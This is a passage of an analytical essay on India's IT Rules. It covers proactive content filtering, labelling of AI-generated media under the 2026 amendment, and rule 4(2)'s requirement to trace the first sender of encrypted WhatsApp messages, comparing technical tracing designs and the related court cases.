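The experts' objections about timing and due process were weaker. Rule 4(4) doesn't require platforms to check posts before publication, and the notice to users who try to open the material suggests it may already be online. Users can also dispute removals that a large platform makes on its own initiative, though rule 4(8) limits that right to content on the rule 3(1)(b) list. A platform that deletes a copy of a post banned by official notice might argue that it is acting under rule 3(1)(d) and has no obligation to the user.

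The best defence of the rule in 2021 was that it required platforms only to "endeavour" to use automated tools, so a platform could argue that a particular tool was too inaccurate or too intrusive. Still, a company that did nothing risked losing its safe harbour, and the 36-hour deadline for obeying each notice already gave companies good reason to automate.

Since 20 February 2026, large platforms can no longer defend having no automated tools by saying that they tried and decided against them. In the amendment that cut the takedown limit to three hours, MeitY also removed the word "endeavour", so these platforms must now "deploy appropriate technical measures". The two categories of content and the three safeguards stayed the same. The word "appropriate" still lets a platform reject a bad tool, and the rule doesn't require its measures to catch everything.

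### India's reply and the monthly reports

India did not answer either objection. In the text that Ten News published, proactive removal appears only in the annex, as an item that large platforms must include in their monthly reports. The annex lists their other extra duties in some detail but leaves out rule 4(4). The omission is odd, because searching for known images of child abuse is an obvious way to carry out the Supreme Court's direction in *Prajwala*, which India cited elsewhere in its reply.

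The monthly reports show how much platforms remove. In its first report, in 2021, Facebook said it had acted on more than 30 million items, according to Business Standard. About 25 million of these were spam. Another 1.8 million contained adult nudity or sexual activity, and Facebook found 99.6% of them proactively.

That last figure means that Facebook found almost all of the items it acted on before a user reported them. It does not measure accuracy, because a filter that wrongly removed lawful posts before anyone complained would also have a very high proactive rate. Most of the removals were also unrelated to rule 4(4), since Facebook removes spam and nudity under its own standards.

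Publishing more reports has not solved this problem. Kieran Maynard's *India IT Rules Compliance Reports* collects filings from 2021 to 2026 by companies including Google, X, ShareChat and Meta, but warns that the figures are not comparable across sections and mix exact counts with approximations and percentages. Meta (2024) cautioned in one of its India reports that the numbers did not cover all its enforcement.

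Rule 4(1)(d) requires platforms to publish the number of items they remove through automated monitoring. It doesn't require them to publish how many of those removals were mistakes, in total or by language, though the government can ask for more information. Meta has recently begun to publish data on the precision of its enforcement, meaning the share of its removals that were correct, but these figures are global and could hide a poor record in a language with relatively few users.

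### AI-generated content

The February 2026 amendment also introduced duties on "synthetically generated information", meaning pictures, video or audio created or altered with a computer so that they seem authentic and could pass for a real person or event. The term doesn't cover text. It also excludes routine edits such as colour correction, and good-faith uses such as translation, if they don't misrepresent the original.

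Services that let people make or share AI-generated content must label it prominently or, if it is audio, put a spoken disclosure at the start. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make it. They must not let users remove the label or metadata. The new rule 4(1A) also requires large platforms to ask users, before publishing anything, whether it is AI-generated, and to use technical measures to check the answer.

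This check takes place at upload, and the experts had wrongly interpreted the 2021 Rules as including one. It looks for AI-generated content rather than unlawful content and usually leads to a label rather than a deletion, so an error normally does less harm. The harm can still be serious, because if a platform wrongly labels a genuine video of police violence as AI-generated, many viewers will dismiss it.

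Rule 3(3) widens the filtering duty more directly. Services that let people make or share AI-generated content must use technical measures to stop users from making or sharing any that breaks the law. The rule specifically covers child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, false documents, material about obtaining weapons, deceptive portrayals of people or events, and anything "vulgar" or "indecent".

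Rule 4(4) applies only to large platforms and two categories of content, whereas rule 3(3) has no size threshold and covers the whole of Indian law. Matching can catch known deepfakes, but deciding whether a new video is indecent or "likely to deceive" requires the kind of judgment that the experts doubted machines could make. The measures under rule 3(3) must be "reasonable and appropriate", but the government did not repeat rule 4(4)'s requirements for human oversight and reviews of bias.

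The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas argues in its *Legislative Update* (2026) that another clause also imposes a duty to search. The clause covers platforms that become aware of a violation "on [their] own accord". The firm is probably reading too much into it, because it only sets out what a platform must do once it knows of a violation. The firm is more persuasive when it argues that the amendment is hard to reconcile with earlier case law, under which platforms were not supposed to decide what is legal.

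The amendment also confirms that a platform does not lose its safe harbour by removing content that its automated tools have found. Without this protection, companies might avoid searching for fear of becoming responsible for what they find. But the amendment does not similarly protect platforms that leave up a post that their tools have flagged and a moderator has judged lawful, so deleting the post is still safer.

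If MeitY adopts the pending draft that would make its guidelines binding, it could specify which filters count as appropriate without amending the Rules again. It already produces such documents, including the *Standard Operating Procedure to curtail dissemination of Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery (NCII) content* (2025) and guidance on the AI rules. Digital Policy Alert's *India* records that MeitY published the AI guidance on the day of the amendment.

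The changes to the Act that the government is considering could have a larger effect. Making platforms liable for what their algorithms promote would give them good reason to screen every post for every kind of illegality before recommending it. That would bring back much of the 2018 draft without any rule that mentions filtering. According to Business Standard, the changes would also give users a faster way to have deepfakes and intimate images removed.

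## Tracing the first sender of an encrypted message

Filters on WhatsApp's servers cannot search its messages because they are encrypted. Rule 4(2) of the IT Rules 2021 separately requires large platforms that mainly provide messaging to be able to identify a message's first sender.

### What rule 4(2) requires

An order to name a sender can come from a court, or from the top civil servant in the central home ministry or a state home department under section 69 of the Information Technology Act, which governs interception and decryption. An electronic copy of the message must accompany the order, so the police must already have the message, usually from someone who received it.

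The order must help to prevent, detect, investigate, prosecute or punish one of these kinds of offence:

- offences related to India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order, including incitement to them
- offences related to rape, sexually explicit material or child sexual abuse material

The offence must carry at least five years in prison, although the rule's wording is so long that a lawyer could argue that the minimum applies only to the sexual offences. Nobody may issue an order if a less intrusive method would identify the sender. The service doesn't have to reveal what any message said, or anything about its other users.

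If a message began abroad, the first person to send it within India counts as its first originator. The police could therefore look for someone in Delhi who forwarded a video from Dubai, even if that person had no part in making it.

Part of the pressure for the rule came from Parliament. According to the Embassy of India, Cairo's *Government notifies Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules*, a committee of the upper house recommended in February 2020 that services be able to identify the first originator of a message. But the committee had been studying pornography on social media and its effect on children, and the government added public order and national security as grounds for tracing.

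### Why WhatsApp can't normally answer

When A sends B a WhatsApp message, A's phone scrambles it with a key that only their two phones can work out, and the server passes on the result. If B forwards the message to C, B's phone unscrambles it and scrambles it again with a different key, so the server handles two strings of characters with nothing visible in common.

MediaNama's *WhatsApp encryption FAQ* (2021) uses the example of police asking who sent the words "Anand does not like Nikhil". Even if WhatsApp had kept every encrypted message, it could not search them for that sentence. Comparing hashes, or fingerprints, would not help because the hash of the sentence differs from the hash of any encrypted version.

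The police can still trace a message by hand, by asking a recipient who sent it, then asking that person the same question, and so on. *SoK* (2022), a survey of ways to moderate encrypted services, notes that this breaks no encryption, since every participant was entitled to read the message and knows who sent it to them. But this fails when someone has deleted the message or won't cooperate, and tracing a rumour through hundreds of phones could take months.

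### Attaching the sender's name

In July 2019 the Madras High Court asked V. Kamakoti, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and a member of the government's National Security Advisory Board, how WhatsApp could trace messages. Communications Today reported that he suggested attaching the originator's details to each message. The details could be visible to every later recipient, or the app could encrypt them and WhatsApp would keep the key, decrypting them when it received an order.

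The proposal also lets the writer mark a message as not for forwarding, as the Internet Society's *Traceability in End-to-End Encrypted Environments* (2024) explains. A recipient who forwards it anyway becomes the originator. This sensibly protects people who write to a friend in confidence, if they remember to mark the message.

The encrypted version doesn't need a central list of messages, because the tags stay with the messages on users' phones. The company stores only the key, but anyone who stole it could unlock the tag on any message they had obtained. If the tag travels outside the encrypted part of the message, WhatsApp could read the origin of every message that crosses its servers, not only those named in orders.

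Manoj Prabhakaran, a professor at IIT Bombay, told the Madras High Court that criminals could falsify the tags identifying a message's first sender, according to Legal Era's *IFF files IIT Bombay professors submission in Madras HC*. If the phone writes the tag, a modified app could insert a stranger's number.

Cryptographers have a good answer to this. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (2021) describes a system for identifying the source of a message after enough users complain about it. It makes the tag in four steps:

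1. The writer's phone combines the message with a random number, hashes the result and sends only the hash to the company.
2. The company encrypts the writer's identity, signs it together with the hash, and returns both the encrypted identity and the signature.
3. The phone sends these to the recipient along with the message and the random number, so that the recipient's phone can check that the tag belongs to that message.
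4. Anyone who forwards the message passes on the original tag. Their phone also requests a new tag and discards it, so the company can't tell a forward from a new message.

The random number prevents the company from guessing the text from its hash. A forger can't falsely name someone else as the first sender without controlling that person's account. But the system can't prove who was holding the phone, and a user who copies the text into a new message gets a new tag.

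### Keeping a fingerprint of every message

The government also suggested a library of hashes. A phone would hash each message before encrypting it and send the hash to the company, which would store it with the sender's identity and the time. When the police presented a message, the company would hash it and look for the earliest match.

The main problem with the library is that anyone with access to it could hash a sentence such as "I am pregnant" and find everyone who had sent those exact words. An ordinary graphics card can calculate more than a billion hashes a second, so an intruder could test a huge number of likely sentences. Storage is a smaller problem. If users sent 100 billion messages a day and each entry took 64 bytes, the library would grow by 6.4 terabytes a day, which a company of Meta's size could easily afford to store.

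The Internet Society makes this criticism but also argues that the hashes would not match when someone forwards a message, because each would depend on the keys of the two people talking. These objections apply to different designs. If the hash were computed from the text alone, it would match across conversations, but short messages could be guessed from it. Adding users' secret keys would make guessing harder but would also stop the hashes from matching. Tracing requires matching hashes, so the government would have to use the first design and accept that short messages could be guessed.

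A library of message hashes also produces meaningless results for common phrases, since the first person to type "good morning" has no connection with most later uses. If a user changes one letter of a message, its hash changes completely.

### Following the chain backwards

Tyagi, Miers and colleagues proposed a method called traceback in 2019. The messaging company stores an encrypted record for each message, and the key to that record is sent to the recipient inside the encrypted conversation. When the recipient forwards the message, the new record contains what the company needs to open the previous one. The company cannot read these records until a recipient reports the message and hands over a key. It can then open them one by one, back to the first sender.

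This protects messages that nobody reports, but it exposes bystanders. *Outside Looking In* (2022) gives the example of someone a thousand links from the original sender, whose report would reveal the 999 recipients in between. The company would know their names, though Rule 4(2) doesn't require it to disclose them to the police.

Later schemes avoid most of this. *SoK* (2023), another survey, calls them source tracking. If A writes to B, B forwards to C and C reports the message, the company learns only that A wrote it. Source tracking is probably the best technical reply to the UN experts, and it is much better than the hash library. The 2022 survey found no encrypted service that used any form of message tracing.

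### A worked example

Suppose A writes a false rumour, "Kidnappers are in the village". B retypes it with a small "k" and sends it to C. C forwards B's version to D, who shows it to the police.

| Method | Person named | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Originator tag | B | Retyping creates a new message with B's tag, which C passes on |
| Hash of the text alone | B | A's capital letter gives a different hash, so B's is the earliest match |
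| Hash that includes users' keys | C | D's copy matches only the entry for C's message to D |
| Traceback | B | The chain runs from D through C to B and stops there |
| Source tracking | B | The service treats B's version as a new message |

No method identifies A, who invented the rumour. B may have believed it and wanted to warn the neighbours. If B had copied the text exactly, the simple hash library would have identified A, but the tag, traceback and source tracking would still have identified B. If C had sent a screenshot instead of forwarding the text, every method would have identified C.

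Changing one character can also make B the right person to name. If B changes "now" to "not" in "the polling station is now open", B is responsible for the resulting false report. The software can't distinguish this kind of change from one that leaves the meaning intact. Its result is at best a lead for investigators, and a court should be very reluctant to treat it as proof of authorship.

Tracing is also harder when a message comes from abroad. If someone in Dubai sends a video to India, a tag identifying that person doesn't show who first sent it within India. WhatsApp could tag only accounts with Indian numbers, but it would then get the location wrong for Indians travelling abroad and foreigners visiting India. Phones outside India would also have to preserve the tags, since a message can leave India and come back.

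### The experts' case

The three rapporteurs wrote that rule 4 "may compromise the right to privacy of every Internet user", in a passage that Maktoob Media reprinted. They called encryption an "effective technical safeguard" for privacy. According to LawBeat, they also feared "a climate of self-censorship" once people could no longer count on private conversation.

Their complaint that officials could obtain user data without a judge's approval was partly right. A court can order tracing, but a home secretary can also order it under section 69, and the committee that reviews those orders consists of other senior officials. Opinio Juris cited a joint declaration by the UN and Inter-American experts on free expression that requires an independent authority to decide on interception. The section 69 route doesn't meet that standard.

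Self-censorship is harder to measure, and nobody can say how many ordinary users would change what they write. The Centre for Internet and Society's *Why the Madras HC case on WhatsApp traceability could have wider ramifications* quotes a warning that people would become afraid to send or forward messages. This seems likely for some people, such as officials who leak evidence of wrongdoing. An official can now hope that a leak will be untraceable after several forwards, but any later recipient who went to the police could lead them back to that official under even the most careful tracing scheme.

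The experts also warned that rule 6 could extend the heavier duties to "potentially any intermediary", as quoted in The Wire's *IT rules flout intl human rights norms says UN experts*. They overstated this power by calling it "unfettered", since the government must give written reasons and conclude that the service could create a material risk of harm to national security, public order or similar interests. But no judge has to approve the decision, and almost any private messaging app could carry a message that threatens public order. A small service that had promised its users encryption might have to redesign its product or leave India.

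### Is a last resort enough?

In the reply that Ten News published, India defended tracing as a last resort, for when a message already in public circulation was causing serious harm. The government had similarly told WhatsApp in May 2021 that tracing was for "very serious offenses", according to Tech Observer's *WhatsApp moves Delhi High Court to challenge new IT rules* (2021).

The Rule limits when the authorities may trace a message. It excludes minor offences, requires the authorities to consider other methods and doesn't make WhatsApp disclose the content of messages. But WhatsApp would still have to build the tracing system before any request came. Because it can't know which messages the police will later ask about, it would have to make all of them traceable. India's reply doesn't mention encryption.

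How much this would harm everyone's privacy depends on the design. A library of plain hashes would be a serious intrusion for all users, whereas with source tracking the company couldn't identify a message's author until a recipient handed over the message. Biyani and Choudhury (2021), in *Internet Impact Brief*, argue that a service could link a known message to its author only by accessing every message in the chain. They overlook tags, which link a message to its author without showing the company any text. Still, the Rule doesn't require the least intrusive design, and the government proposed the hash library.

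India also described the Rule as narrower than it is. It replied that the Rules seek information only about a message "that resulted in an offence". But its own annex lists prevention among the purposes, so an order can come before any offence. The Rule doesn't require the message to be in public circulation either.

India's reply lists "depicting a woman in a bad light" among the harms, a phrase that could cover an unkind cartoon of a female minister. The annex lists much narrower offences, concerning rape, sexually explicit material and child sexual abuse material. The Rule prevails over a diplomatic note, so the reply's loose wording gives the police no extra power. But it suggests that an official might read the power broadly, and a case in Kerala soon showed that this risk was real.

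### The orders in Tripura and Kerala

In May 2023, a forged resignation letter from the Chief Minister of Tripura, a state in north-east India, spread on social media. At the request of the police, a magistrate in Agartala ordered WhatsApp to identify the first sender. According to SFLC.in's *Tripura’s Traceability Trials and Tribulations*, WhatsApp objected that the order had ignored less intrusive methods and that nobody had shown a threat to public order.

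The Tripura High Court temporarily suspended the order that autumn. India Today NE's *Tripura high court grants interim relief to WhatsApp* reports that it did so because the lower court had not properly considered the extent of any threat to public order. The case was still before the High Court in May 2024.

Tracing might not have found the forger anyway. According to Agrawal (2023), in *WhatsApp traceability under IT Rules, 2021 faces Tripura test*, the item was a screenshot and had also appeared on Facebook. The first person to send it on WhatsApp could have saved it from there.

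The Kerala case began when a woman politician complained that messages had outraged her modesty and tarnished her image. A magistrate issued an order under rule 4(2) in November 2023 and later summoned WhatsApp's representative in India. *Kerala HC stays summons issued to WhatsApp India Rep* (Biju, 2024) reports that the High Court stayed the summons in February 2024, after WhatsApp argued that the alleged offence carried less than five years in prison. Although the complaint fits India's phrase about a woman "in a bad light" quite well, the Rule apparently didn't cover it.

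Both orders came from courts, which complicates the experts' demand for judicial oversight. The magistrates didn't apply the Rule's conditions carefully, and the High Courts intervened because WhatsApp had the money and the motive to appeal. A smaller service might have complied. Home secretaries may also have issued orders that the public doesn't know about, since the interception rules require services to keep them confidential.

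### WhatsApp's challenge in Delhi

In May 2021, WhatsApp asked the Delhi High Court to declare rule 4(2) unconstitutional and beyond the government's powers under the Act, according to Oneindia's *Delhi HC asks Centre to respond to pleas by FB, WhatsApp*. It also asked for protection from criminal liability if it failed to comply.

At a hearing in April 2024, WhatsApp's lawyer Tejas Karia told the judges that "if we are told to break encryption, then WhatsApp goes", according to Maktoob Media's *We will leave India if told to break encryption*. India is WhatsApp's largest market, with between 536 million and 854 million monthly users, according to Greenleaf's *India's Supreme Court threatens Meta over WhatsApp data sharing*. Leaving would therefore be extremely costly for the company, and the threat is better evidence of how much is at stake than of what the law requires.

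The judges acknowledged the right to privacy but said balance was needed in cases such as communal violence. They set the next hearing for August 2024 so that related cases could arrive from other courts. The Supreme Court had ordered those transfers in March, according to Editorji's *WhatsApp's big warning*. The case was still on the court's list in February 2025. *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To-End Encryption?* (Naregal, 2026) described it as pending in August 2026, and the court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The Rule has remained law throughout.

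### Podchasov v. Russia

Naregal looks for an answer in a European judgment. In 2017 Russia's security service ordered Telegram to supply the information needed to decrypt the messages of six terrorism suspects. Telegram refused, saying the six used end-to-end encryption and it couldn't comply without weakening the protection of all its users. Anton Podchasov, an ordinary user, took the matter to the European Court of Human Rights.

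In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights held that Russia had violated the applicant's right to respect for private life and correspondence. The court accepted that fighting terrorism and crime was a legitimate aim, but found the duty to decrypt disproportionate because it risked forcing services to weaken encryption for everyone, including people who posed no threat. The ruling supports the UN experts' most important point, since an order that names only six people can still affect millions.

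The judgment doesn't bind India, which is not a party to the European Convention. The Russian law was also much harsher than India's Rule. It required services to store the contents of all communications for six months and gave the security services direct access to them, while India's Rule requires services to identify the first sender but not to hand over the text of a message. The Russian government also gave the Court no evidence that Telegram could decrypt some users' messages without affecting other users. India could at least present Kamakoti's proposal or a source-tracking scheme to the judges in Delhi and argue that it leaves messages unreadable.

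The European Court quoted a 2022 report in which the UN human rights office said that duties to trace messages "could also require the weakening of encryption standards". The office recommended other ways to investigate, including better-funded police work, undercover operations and the analysis of metadata, such as records of who contacted whom and when. Metadata can also be very intrusive, but the police can request it for particular suspects without making every message traceable to its author.
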